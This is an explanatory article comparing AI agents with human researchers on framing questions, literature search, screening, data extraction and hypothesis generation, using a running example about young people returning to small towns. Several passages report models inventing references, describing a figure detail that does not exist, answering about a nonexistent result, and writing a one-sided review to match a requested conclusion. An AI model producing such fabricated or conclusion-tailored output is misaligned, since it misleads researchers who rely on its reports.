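# AI agents and human researchers compared on framing, literature synthesis, theorising and research design

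## What upstream research involves and how agents and people are compared on it

Upstream research is the work that comes before anyone collects or analyses data, and it has four parts. Framing means deciding what the problem is, why it matters and what would count as an answer. Synthesising the literature means finding out what is already known and how far people agree on it. Theorising means proposing an explanation that could turn out to be wrong. Choosing a design means deciding what evidence to gather and what to compare in order to test the explanation.

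For decades, software helped social scientists mainly with the later stages of research, such as calculation and text classification. Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, says this changed around 2024, when large language models began to produce research designs and causal diagrams as well as prose. Researchers have since started to compare these systems with people on upstream tasks. The results are hard to interpret without knowing what each side received, who scored the work and which humans took part.

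### One project, from hunch to design

Suppose a sociologist notices two market towns, an hour apart and with similar wages. One keeps most of its young people, while the other has lost a third of its twenty-somethings in fifteen years. Framing means turning that observation into a research question. "Lost" could mean that many people leave at eighteen or that few come back at twenty-eight. Young people leave nearly every town for university, so the sociologist decides to study why they do or don't return. The sociologist also decides that an answer must explain differences between towns as well as the choices of individuals.

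The sociologist then reads the existing research. Economists have written about wages and rents, geographers about transport, and sociologists about family ties. Some of their findings conflict, perhaps because some studies count students as residents of the university town and others do not. The sociologist may well need to revise the question after this reading.

The theory might be that when a town's college closes, teenagers travel away to study two years earlier, form friendships and partnerships elsewhere, and so return less often. Zhang writes this kind of claim as X → M → Y under conditions C. Here X is the closure, M is the ties formed elsewhere, Y is the low rate of return, and C is the lack of a quick train home. The theory rules out a large effect from a closure where the trains are good.

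For the design, the sociologist could compare towns whose college closed with similar towns whose college stayed open, before and after the closure. Economists call this difference-in-differences. It is an identification strategy, the argument and method a study uses to separate cause from association. Its weak point is that a college may have closed because young people were already leaving.

### Language models, reasoning models and agents

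A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a prompt, it produces a continuation, such as an answer, a summary or a computer program. A reasoning model is an LLM trained further to work through a problem at length before it answers. Users can often set how much of this work it does. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Neon has four "thinking levels", according to Constantin (2026) in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*.

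An AI agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools, files and memory. A surrounding program sends the model a goal and a list of permitted actions, such as searching a database or running code. The model names an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a final product. Zhang treats the difference between a chatbot and an agent as architectural, because an agent can carry its files and notes from the literature review through to the manuscript. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) places assistants and agents on a continuum of autonomy and points out that commercial tools sold as assistants, such as ChatGPT Deep Research, already do some of what agents do.

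Zhang's own system, scholar-skill, illustrates the steps with 26 skills that plug into Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line tool. If the sociologist typed in the hunch about the two towns, the system would clarify the puzzle, generate several angles on it, scan the literature and write a question that names a population, a context and a mechanism. Five sub-agents, including a methodologist and a devil's advocate, would then criticise the candidate questions. Another skill sorts the literature into six categories: established findings, contested findings, null findings, mechanisms, methods, and a gap statement that names the closest earlier paper. Other skills derive hypotheses and pick an identification strategy. Zhang offers the system as an illustration and did not compare its output with that of researchers.

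Some of the best evidence on "AI" and researchers concerns models in a chat window, with no research agent built around them. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, gave the same long survey to 25 models, through their ordinary chat interfaces, and to 73 human researchers. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, varied what was built around the model, running each of five models in five set-ups that ranged from a single request for an idea to a tournament in which agents generate, rank and rewrite competing hypotheses.

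### What the agent receives at the start

Every comparison has to begin somewhere, and whatever the experimenters supply is work that they have already done.

| Starting material | What it would be in the town project | Upstream work still open |
|---|---|---|
| A field or topic | "Rural population change" | All four tasks |
| Seed papers | Five abstracts on youth migration | Finding a question nearby, further reading, theory, design |
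| A finished research question | "Does the closure of a college reduce the return of young adults?" | Reading, theory, design |
| A stated puzzle with its variables and analysis | "Here are 13 facts about each town. Which five best predict loss, and in which direction?" | Theory |

Few studies give an agent only a research field. The closest is MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Chen and colleagues with 201 topics drawn from workshops. Language models (LLM judges) score the results in place of human experts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the benchmark in its survey of earlier evaluations.

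Tang and Yang began each run with the titles and abstracts of five seed papers, one anchor and four related to it. Four of the five set-ups could also search a database for more. The five abstracts already mark out a topic, so these runs test how far an agent moves from a given starting point and provide little evidence of whether it could have found that starting point itself.

Kirgis and colleagues gave the agent a finished question from a paper that was not yet public. The agent still had to read, form hypotheses, choose a design and carry out the study. Someone else had already found a question worth months of work, which in many fields is a rarer achievement than the steps left to the agent.

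The survey by Li and colleagues fixed more than that. A separate panel of scholars had chosen 13 variables, and the statistical analysis was settled in advance. Participants picked the five variables they expected to best predict whether an academic paper discusses racial or gender inequality, along with three pairs of variables whose combination they expected to matter, and explained their choices. This isolates theorising, but a high score doesn't show whether a model would have thought of the variables itself.

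### Ways of scoring, and what each can miss

A research question can't be checked when it is first written, the way a proof assistant can check a proof or running a program can show whether it works. In *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) stress the difference between critique and verification: a critic can notice that a claim looks unsupported, but establishing whether it is true requires data, code or experiments. Most scores for upstream work are based on critique or on a measurable proxy for quality.

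In **blind expert ratings**, experts grade ideas or theories without knowing who wrote them. In the study by Li and colleagues, two full professors rated samples of 160 and 80 theories, and an LLM judge rated all 784. The criteria were clarity, causal reasoning, depth, creativity and persuasiveness, but not accuracy. The LLM judge gave higher marks to theories with more causal paths, even though those theories did not tend to make better predictions. The professors' marks agreed closely with the judge's (a correlation of 0.82), so using human raters instead would probably not have solved the problem. Raters may also be able to guess whether a human or a model wrote a theory from its length. Before they saw any results, the models wrote explanations of about 270 to 300 words, and the humans wrote about 120 to 130.

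Conference peer review is also a form of blind rating, and it is noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

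**Distance between embeddings.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Real embeddings are long; those in the study by Li and colleagues have 3,072 numbers, none with a simple label. Two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the first stand for how much a text concerns work and the second for how much it concerns family, and take three explanations of why the young leave:

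- A, mostly about work: (4, 3)
- B, mostly about family: (3, 4)
- C, entirely about family: (0, 5)

Each text can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. All three arrows have length 5, so the cosine for A and B is (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine, so it is 0.04 between A and B, 0.40 between A and C, and 0.20 between B and C. Cosine distance depends only on direction, so a text at (8, 6) would be at distance zero from A.

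Tang and Yang average such distances over all pairs of ideas in a research area to measure how widely the ideas spread. In the example, this average is about 0.21. They also measure how far each idea lies from the centre of its five seed papers.

The method takes little effort and works on hundreds of thousands of texts, but distance doesn't measure merit, since a confused idea can also be far from everything else. Two rival hypotheses, for example that a railway station draws young people away from a town and that it keeps them there, may be very close together because they share nearly all their words. Machine-written ideas that all fill in the same template may also look more alike than their content is.

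**Agreement with data.** Experimenters compare a participant's prediction with results the participant has not seen. Li and colleagues coded each answer as a list of 13 entries: +1 for a variable expected to raise the chance that a paper discusses inequality, −1 for one expected to lower it, and 0 for one left out. The correct list came from a statistical analysis of tens of thousands of papers, and the score is the cosine between the two lists. When each list has five nonzero entries, a variable picked in both adds 0.2 if the signs match and subtracts 0.2 if they differ. A score of 0.4 therefore means two more matches than mismatches, and random guessing averages zero.

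Of the scores, this is the hardest to inflate with persuasive writing, but it also has weaknesses. The patterns are correlations, and a theory can predict a correlation for the wrong reason. The papers date from 2005 to 2021, so the held-out results already existed, and the models may have seen many of the papers in training.

Tang and Yang counted how many of a field's most frequent keywords in the following year also appeared in the machine-written ideas. This measure favours ideas on popular topics. If next year's migration papers are all about remote work, a sound idea about college closures gets no credit.

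Kirgis and colleagues asked each unpublished paper's authors to review the agent's attempt at the same question, which they call shadow evaluation. These graders have spent months on the problem and can spot a weak data set that a hurried referee would accept. They also know that a machine wrote the paper and may prefer their own approach, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The method is slow, so the study covers only two papers.

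### Who stands for the humans

"Human researchers" can mean doctoral students, senior experts or the published record, and the choice can tilt a result before any scoring starts.

Li and colleagues recruited 13 professors and 60 doctoral students, so more than four fifths of the people in the human average are students. The professors all worked on prejudice, inequality or related subjects, while the students could come from any specialism. These differences in background mattered little for most of the predictions. On the hardest, which concerned pairs of variables that predict papers on gender inequality, people who had published on the topic averaged 0.118, the models −0.013 and the other participants −0.042. The models therefore scored about the same as the non-experts and below the experts, although with 17 experts the latter gap falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.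 Effort also matters to the comparison, because the participants, who were offered authorship, typically spent a little over two hours on the survey, far less than scholars spend on their own theories.

Tang and Yang used published papers as their baseline. These had already passed their authors' own judgement and usually peer review, and the ideas the researchers dropped along the way are not in the database. The machine-written ideas were filtered only for completeness and correct format, which left 219,655 of 232,800 runs. This difference probably favours the humans on citations and on next year's keywords. Its effect on the spread of ideas is harder to guess, because referees may reject odd work as well as bad work. The comparison of distance from the seed papers is also uneven, because a human paper was included if it cited any one of the five, perhaps in passing, whereas the agent was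 given all five at the start.

### Why the model and date belong with every finding

Averages over several models can hide how the strongest one performs. Tang and Yang tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and four small models whose weights anyone can download. Over the whole data set, the papers that the machine-written ideas resembled had fewer citations than those that the human follow-on work resembled. GPT-5.4 alone showed no such gap. But it also produced the narrowest range of ideas of the five, so a stronger model does not score better on every measure.

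Models also change faster than studies are published. Jedlička reports that leading models often scored below 10 per cent in early 2025 and above 40 per cent by mid-2026 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. According to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Fable 5.2 followed in November. It scored 74.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by agents, compared with 52.6 per cent for Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

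In late 2026 the strongest public models are Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis placed both ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested that summer ran on older models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a new trial can show whether the newer models would do better on the same questions, and their high benchmark rank is weak evidence that they would. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried both models and four others on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

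## Searching and synthesising the literature

Medical researchers have a procedure with written rules for reading the literature, called the systematic review. A team publishes its protocol in advance, searches several databases, checks every record against fixed criteria, extracts the key data from each qualifying study, and combines the results. The average review takes months or even years, according to *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026). Because each step leaves a record, experimenters can compare an agent with people one step at a time, and most of these experiments have been in medicine. The sociologist who wants to know whether a college closure keeps young people from coming back would take the same steps with looser rules and finish by stating what nobody has yet studied.

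| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A question, turned into queries | A list of titles and abstracts | Relevant studies lie outside the database or use other words |
| Screening | The list and the criteria for inclusion | A shorter list to read in full | A relevant study drops out for good |
| Data extraction | Full texts and a list of fields to fill in | A table with a row for each study | A plausible wrong number, or a limitation left out |
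| Synthesis | The table | An account of what is settled and what is disputed | Weak and strong studies count equally |
| Stating the gap | The account | A claim about what is missing | The study exists, but the search missed it |

### Search and retrieval

A librarian's search is a string of words and synonyms that anyone can rerun. AI search tools take a question in plain language and look for papers with a similar meaning. The more agentic ones then process the results, follow their citations and search again. Booth writes in *A Discussion of Agentic Tools for Literature Identification* that one such tool, Undermind, goes through hundreds or thousands of papers this way before it produces a report.

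All that searching can still miss relevant work. Booth, a professor of evidence synthesis, points out that Undermind and two other tools, Elicit and Consensus, depend heavily on the same database, Semantic Scholar, so it is unclear how much searching all three adds. The tools favour well-indexed and open-access papers and tend to miss grey literature, the reports that governments and charities publish outside journals. In the town project, that could include the council's own study of the closure. Booth also cites Lau and Golder's 2025 comparison of Elicit with traditional searching in four case studies. A high share of what Elicit returned was relevant, but it missed too much to replace the traditional search. Elicit's output has also varied when researchers repeated a search, according to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of findings about such tools.

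An LLM on its own answers from patterns in its training data, so when asked about an obscure paper, it tends to produce what similar papers usually report. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a set of documents for the passages closest to the question and copies them into the prompt before the model answers. The model can then copy real titles, authors and numbers from the prompt, so it invents references less often. But the procedure doesn't check that the answer agrees with the passages.

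*AI-Assisted Literature Work*, a teaching document from the University of British Columbia's School of Population and Public Health, shows that AI systems can still misreport a paper even when they have the right one to draw on. The instructor took a statistics paper that had tested a method with sets of one, three and four learning algorithms, and asked 25 systems for the result with two, which does not exist. Nineteen systems pointed this out, and two gave a number before correcting themselves. The other four answered as if the result existed, and one of them, ChatGPT Instant, described a green line that does not appear in the paper's figure. One question about one paper can't establish an error rate. Two runs also gave opposite answers when asked whether the paper had evaluated a particular estimator, which it mentions but does not test.

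### Invented references and the verified citation pool

Before retrieval was common, chatbots often invented references. In 2023 Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, and found that 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 per cent of GPT-4's were invented (cited in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, 2026). Many of the invented references combined real authors' names with made-up titles. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots the inclusion criteria of 11 reviews on a shoulder condition. By their definition, GPT-4 invented 29 per cent of its references and Google's Bard 91 per cent. GPT-4 found only 14 per cent of the papers the human reviewers had used.

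More recent systems search the web, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often the links they give are dead. The researchers tried every link and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. They counted a dead link as invented if it had no archived copy, although a few of these may be real pages that were never archived. Across ten models and agents, between 3 and 13 per cent of links were counted as invented.

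Deep-research agents, which search in many steps and return a long report, invented 10.7 per cent of their links on average, against 4.8 per cent for simpler systems that search once. Most of the difference comes from Google's agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links and had a rate of 13.3 per cent. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5 per cent, lower than six of the eight simpler systems. All these products date from 2025 or earlier. In a second test with somewhat newer models, Rao and colleagues counted all dead links, whether invented or out of date. The rate was 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 9.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ranged from 4 per cent in mathematics to 17 per cent in medicine.

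When the researchers let the models call a link-checking program and revise their answers, the share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, called the program but kept proposing links it had already flagged.

A working link may still lead to a page that does not support the claim, and Rao and colleagues did not test for that. References to real papers can also contain wrong details. Earlier studies summarised in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) found that models get titles right most often and DOIs, the permanent identifiers of papers, least often. One of those studies found that accuracy rises with a paper's citation count. This can be a problem for upstream work, because the closest earlier paper to a new question may be recent and little cited.

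Zhang's scholar-skill has a safeguard against invented references, which works as follows.

1. Before any drafting, the system searches the researcher's own library in Zotero, a reference manager. The papers it confirms there go into a list, the verified citation pool.
2. During drafting, the model may insert only citations from the pool. The system treats anything the model "remembers" from training as unreliable.
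3. After drafting, the system compares every citation with the pool and replaces any that isn't there with a flag that a citation is needed.
4. A separate skill then checks the references themselves. It looks in the local library first, then in the databases CrossRef, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and finally on the open web. Each reference gets a label for the place where it turned up, and the skill flags the rest for removal.
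5. If the citations don't pass, the system stops before the next phase.

These steps establish only that a paper exists. Suppose the sociologist's draft cites a paper in the pool for the claim that closures reduce the number of young people who return, but the paper found no such effect. The citation would still pass every check, because the paper is real and is in the library. The pool also depends on what the researcher has already collected, which may not include a paper that would refute the argument. Zhang gives no error rates for the safeguard.

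Someone still has to open the source to catch a citation that doesn't support its claim. An instructor at the UBC School of Population and Public Health recommends checking every extracted claim against its source and marking it as verified, ambiguous, not found or in conflict with the source.

### Screening and its arithmetic

To automate screening, researchers give an LLM the inclusion criteria and a record's title and abstract, then ask whether to keep or drop the record. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* gives three reasons why this task should suit LLMs better than open-ended synthesis. The texts are short, the answer is a simple choice, and the model can treat each record separately, whereas people's standards may shift over a long list.

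Three measures describe how well a screener performs. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant records the screener keeps. Specificity is the share of irrelevant records it drops. Precision is the share of kept records that are relevant.

Suppose the sociologist's search returns 5,000 records, 100 of them relevant, and a model screens all 5,000 with 95 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity.

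| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 95 | 490 | 585 |
| Dropped | 5 | 4,410 | 4,415 |
| Total | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

The model finds 95 of the 100 relevant records and also keeps a tenth of the 4,900 irrelevant ones, which gives 490 false alarms. Precision is therefore only 95 / 585, or about 16 per cent, but the sociologist now has 585 records to go through instead of 5,000. A false alarm wastes some time at the next stage, while a missed study is usually lost, because nobody goes back to the dropped records.

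Precision depends heavily on how rare the relevant records are. If half of a set of 800 records were relevant, the same model would keep 380 relevant records and 40 others, for a precision of 90 per cent. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* covers six models from 2024 or earlier. On a balanced set of 800 records, the highest sensitivity for any model was 100 per cent, against 77.5 per cent for the best human. The highest precision was 93 per cent, which is unlikely in an ordinary search because relevant papers are scarce.

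### People and models screening the same records

Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, report one of the largest advantages for a machine. Their system, otto-SR, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for data extraction, according to UBC Wiki. They compared it with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 records from five reviews, and took the original reviewers' decisions after full-text screening as the correct answers. The system's sensitivity was 96.7 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent for the researchers. Specificity was almost equal, at 97.9 per cent for the system and 98.1 per cent for the researchers, so the system did not find more relevant records simply by accepting more records overall.

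*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) tested newer models on a vaguer topic and found no such advantage. The review was about the social meaning of gaze, which is hard to pin down because a study can mention eye contact throughout without being about what it means to people. In March 2026, the review's lead and seven LLM runs each screened all 1,131 records, and a team of four trained student assistants divided the same records among themselves.

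In the end, 316 records were eligible. The lead, the team and two runs of GPT-5.4 each kept 82 to 83 per cent of them, so each missed more than 50. Each kept between 42 and 45 per cent of the whole set. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro kept slightly more of the eligible records, 83.9 per cent, but it also kept more of the whole set, 57 per cent. The lead and the team agreed on only 73 per cent of records, and GPT-5.4 agreed with each of them about as often.

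These sensitivities are probably overestimates for every screener. The researchers sought the full text only for records that at least one of four chosen screeners had kept, so an eligible study that all four dropped does not lower anyone's sensitivity. The lead also made every final decision on eligibility, which may have favoured the lead's own screening.

The criteria probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Medical reviews often specify a treatment, a type of patient and a type of trial, and an abstract usually states all of these. The question of why young people return to a town is closer to the gaze review. The set-up also matters. Figalová and colleagues worked in ordinary chat windows, and GPT-5.4's sensitivity fell from 83 to 67 per cent when they uploaded all the records in one file instead of about 100 at a time.

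The same model can also miss different studies from run to run. The two GPT-5.4 runs had the same instructions and nearly the same scores, yet they disagreed on 94 records, 29 of them eligible. Keeping every record that either run kept would have found about 87 per cent of the eligible studies, but would have left more records to read.

Other results are just as uneven. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* reports sensitivities of 90 to 100 per cent for two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1, on five health reviews. Sensitivity ranged from 46 to 100 per cent across the platforms in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Literature Review Platforms at Task-Level Against Human-Led Baselines* (2026). *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on Llama and Mistral models.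 Sensitivity averaged 84 per cent, but specificity averaged only 37 per cent, so the models kept nearly two thirds of the irrelevant records on average.

Clear instructions help models screen papers. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tested 22 models with downloadable weights on a real review that began with 42,981 records. Prompts that made the models consider reasons for exclusion as well as inclusion scored 29 per cent higher than a generic prompt on a combined measure of sensitivity and precision that favours sensitivity. For full texts, showing the models earlier decisions with the researchers' reasons also helped.

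Zabaleta and Lin combined the votes of several models, which kept every relevant record in their test set and cut human screening by about 90 per cent. They then applied this method to the remaining records and rechecked 500 of the 36,816 that it dropped. Two were relevant. That is only 0.4 per cent, but the same rate across all the dropped records would mean roughly 150 missed papers, compared with the 1,819 that the review kept at this stage. An estimate from two cases is very rough.

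Some reviewers already divide the work between models and people. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, used a DeepSeek model and a Mistral model to screen abstracts independently, and a person settled their disagreements. That person would not see a study that both models wrongly excluded. Of the review's 1,484 records, 602 had no abstract and had to be handled differently.

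Cochrane, the international network known for rigorous medical reviews, is running a fairer test of such tools. Its CESAR project uses a design from drug trials that compares several AI tools with a shared human-only control and lets the organisers add or drop tools as results come in. The protocol, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, covers screening and data extraction within real reviews. Cochrane began training review teams on two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and aimed for results in the latter part of 2026.

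Speed is less in doubt. AI could make a whole review nearly 20 times faster, with people still checking the work, according to a paper from Oxford and Imperial College London reported in Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (2026).

### Extracting data from the papers

People make errors in about 15 per cent of the data items they extract for systematic reviews, according to methodological studies that Tahmasebi and colleagues cite, though most are minor, such as rounding mistakes. Cao and colleagues compared otto-SR with graduate-level researchers on 4,495 data points from 495 studies, using blinded adjudication to settle the correct values. Otto-SR was correct on 93.1 per cent of them, compared with 79.7 per cent for the researchers. *Improving Evidence Synthesis with Artificial Intelligence* also reports more accurate extraction by AI than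 by people, with an accuracy of 97 per cent. Accuracy was lower on the platforms in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Literature Review Platforms at Task-Level Against Human-Led Baselines*, ranging from 30 to 81 per cent.

Part of the spread may come from what reviewers ask models to extract. Zabaleta and Lin had their models fill in six fields for 888 papers. Accuracy was 97 per cent for the year of publication. For the computational approach, where one paper can belong to several categories, the overlap between the model's choices and the researchers' was 0.37 out of 1 (the number of categories both chose, divided by the number either chose). The strongest models recovered only 30 per cent of the evaluation results that the researchers had marked, and 25 per cent of the limitations. The leading commercial models were not in the test and may do better. But accuracy on sample sizes and dates is weak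 evidence that a model will notice a study's shortcomings.

Well-formatted output can also contain a wrong number. The instructor at the UBC School of Population and Public Health asked several tools to extract results in a fixed machine-readable format. One tool found the right table and returned a valid file, but gave 0.79 where the paper had 0.81. The instructor suggests asking for the row, column, page and a quotation from the table with every number, then making a second pass to find each number again.

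### Whether coverage amounts to comprehension

Zhang estimates that a person needs two to three weeks to read and synthesise 100 to 200 papers, while scholar-skill can query a library of 20,000 items in seconds and produce a synthesis in under ten minutes. Zhang warns that "coverage is not comprehension", meaning that an agent can summarise a database's contents but can't identify which findings are credible or important to the field. Zhang argues for this claim without testing it, and the evidence only partly supports it.

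Better coverage can change a review's conclusion, even when the reviewer has excellent judgement. Cao and colleagues used otto-SR to redo and update 12 Cochrane reviews, and it found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. After people checked the output, the combined result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

The evidence on spotting weak studies is mixed. Medical reviewers rate each study's risk of bias with checklists that cover, for example, how a trial assigned its patients. Cao and colleagues compared otto-SR's ratings of 345 studies with an adjudicated standard. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the result was 0.98 for the randomised trial checklist and 0.74 for the diagnostic test checklist. The AI Search Evidence Wiki concludes from other research that general-purpose LLMs have not been shown to be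 able to make such judgements alone. It adds that pairing a model with a person seems to help with simple checklists, but much less where the judgement depends on context.

Both findings can be true, because a good checklist has already turned much of the expert's judgement into explicit questions. The sociologist has no such checklist, so whoever reads the migration studies must already know to ask how each one counted students.

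Weighing studies that disagree is harder still, and the evidence on how well AI does it is mostly anecdotal. Booth put a question to Consensus, which displays how many papers it classes as yes, possibly, mixed or no. It classed six papers as yes and seven as one of the other answers, yet its written summary was positive. Counting votes is a poor method because it gives a case report the same weight as a large randomised trial. Some of the thirteen papers were reviews, so the same evidence may have been counted twice. Tools that work from full texts may do better. Booth mentions a 2024 claim that PaperQA2, an agent of this kind, made fewer reasoning errors than are found in human-written summaries.

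The wording of a request can also determine the conclusion. Booth asked Claude for a short scientific review demonstrating that eggs are good for hair loss, and it wrote one without references. Where it lacked direct evidence from trials, it relied on the nutritional content of eggs. The instructor at the UBC School of Population and Public Health found a less obvious version of the problem. When the instructor asked a model in a fresh chat how three papers used a certain statistical method, it listed the places where the method appeared. In a chat where the instructor had just supplied a theoretical idea linking the papers, the model gave an expert-sounding account built on that idea. Someone who saw only the second answer might think the model had found the connection itself.

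Naming the real gap depends on all the earlier steps. If one existing study already answers the sociologist's question, a screener with a sensitivity of 82 per cent, about the level of both the people and GPT-5.4 in the gaze review, would drop it nearly one time in five. The agent could then report a gap that doesn't exist. Zhang's requirement that a gap statement name the closest earlier paper lets the researcher open that paper and see how close it comes, but it doesn't help if the search missed a closer one.

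Authors also often state what their study could not settle, and these limitations are among the best clues to a gap in the literature. Zabaleta and Lin's strongest models recovered a quarter of these limitations. An agent that overlooks most of them has to infer the gap from which topics are missing, and a topic may be missing only because the database does not cover it.

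## Framing problems and generating hypotheses

Someone given the sociologist's finished question, why young people don't return, could suggest answers such as the closed college, house prices or slow trains. Finding the question is a separate task, but most comparisons of AI with human researchers test only whether a model can propose answers to a problem someone else has found.

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle drawn from the introduction of a finished paper. Google's hypothesis-generating system starts from a goal written by a scientist (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) left more of the framing open. They gave people and a model the same broad topic and required each to state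 a problem before proposing a method. But reviewers scored each proposal as a whole, so the results don't show whether people or the model were better at choosing the problem.

### Ideas before there is a question

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *More Than Can Be Said*, tried to test the earlier step. Their benchmark, TF-Bench, has 52 vague "inspirations" in four fields: cancer prognosis, single-cell genomics, extreme weather and brain networks. Forty hint at a scientific problem, and the other twelve do not. One of the twelve describes luggage that fits only after some rearranging, and the system has to develop this into a proposal about the causes of extreme weather. An LLM, Grok 4.3, drafted the inspirations and people revised them, so they are imitations of researchers' hunches.

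Yu and Qiu also built InciteResearch, a system that works in three stages:

1. It asks questions to find out what bothers the researcher, and records the answers as a profile of friction points, motives, constraints, tastes and topic.
2. It lists hidden assumptions behind the proposed direction and scores each for how feasible and how novel it would be to drop it. It multiplies the two scores, picks the assumption with the highest product and restates the problem without it.
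3. It derives a method from the restated problem, then checks whether a simpler method would do and looks for cases in which the method would fail.

In the town project, a hidden assumption might be that a town shrinks because people leave. If dropping it scored 3 for feasibility and 4 for novelty, multiplying the scores would give 12, more than the 10 for an assumption that scored 5 and 2. The new question would then be about who comes back.

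Yu and Qiu compared InciteResearch, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an LLM given a plain prompt. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. InciteResearch averaged 4.25 for novelty against 3.67 for the plain prompt, and 4.40 for impact against 3.81. Its proposals scored lower for feasibility, at 3.09 against 3.44. When Yu and Qiu removed the assumption-breaking stage, novelty fell to 3.50, below the plain prompt's score. Removing the final check made little difference.

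Two professors also rated 26 of the proposals without knowing which system had produced them. They agreed moderately with the models (0.62, where 1 is perfect) and more closely with each other (0.75). All 26 proposals were on cancer prognosis, and nobody did this for the other three fields.

The scoring instructions probably helped InciteResearch, because they told the models to judge novelty by looking for "broken assumptions", and breaking assumptions is what the system does. In the one comparison for which Yu and Qiu give figures, it also produced about ten times as much text as the plain prompt while developing its proposal. No researchers wrote proposals from the same hints, so TF-Bench can't yet show whether an agent finds problems as well as a person does.

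### How agents generate ideas

The five set-ups that Tang and Yang ran cover the main ways of generating ideas with a language model. Four come from published systems.

| Method | What happens | What it might do in the town project |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | The model reads some abstracts and returns one idea | "College closures reduce return" |
| Self-criticism (AI Scientist) | The model criticises and rewrites its idea over several rounds, sometimes after fetching more papers | Adds "only where the trains are slow" |
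| Staged planning (ResearchAgent) | The model finds a problem, then designs a method, then plans an experiment, and other agents score the output along the way | Settles on return as the problem before naming any cause |
| Debate between roles (Agent Laboratory) | Agents with different roles discuss the proposal and revise it | A "demographer" objects that students distort the count |
| Tournament (Co-Scientist) | Agents generate competing hypotheses, compare them, and rewrite the better ones | Sets the closure against house prices |

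The prompts in all five call for novelty, and Agent Laboratory's calls for something "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". The agents in a debate are usually the same model with different instructions, as in Tang and Yang's runs, so the critic may well miss what the proposer misses. Searching the literature can help. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist's reviewing agent a search tool, which stopped the system from inventing hypotheses that looked new but were implausible.

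### The tournament in Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist divides the work among several agents, all running on Google's Gemini models. One generates hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third ranks them by comparing them in pairs, debating the merits of each and picking a winner. A fourth rewrites promising hypotheses, and a fifth tracks which ones are similar. A sixth looks for patterns in the wins and losses and reports them to the others. The scientist can add ideas or criticisms at any point.

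The rankings use Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each hypothesis enters at 1,200 points. Before a match between A and B, the difference between their ratings gives A's expected score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E). S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K sets how far one match can move a rating.

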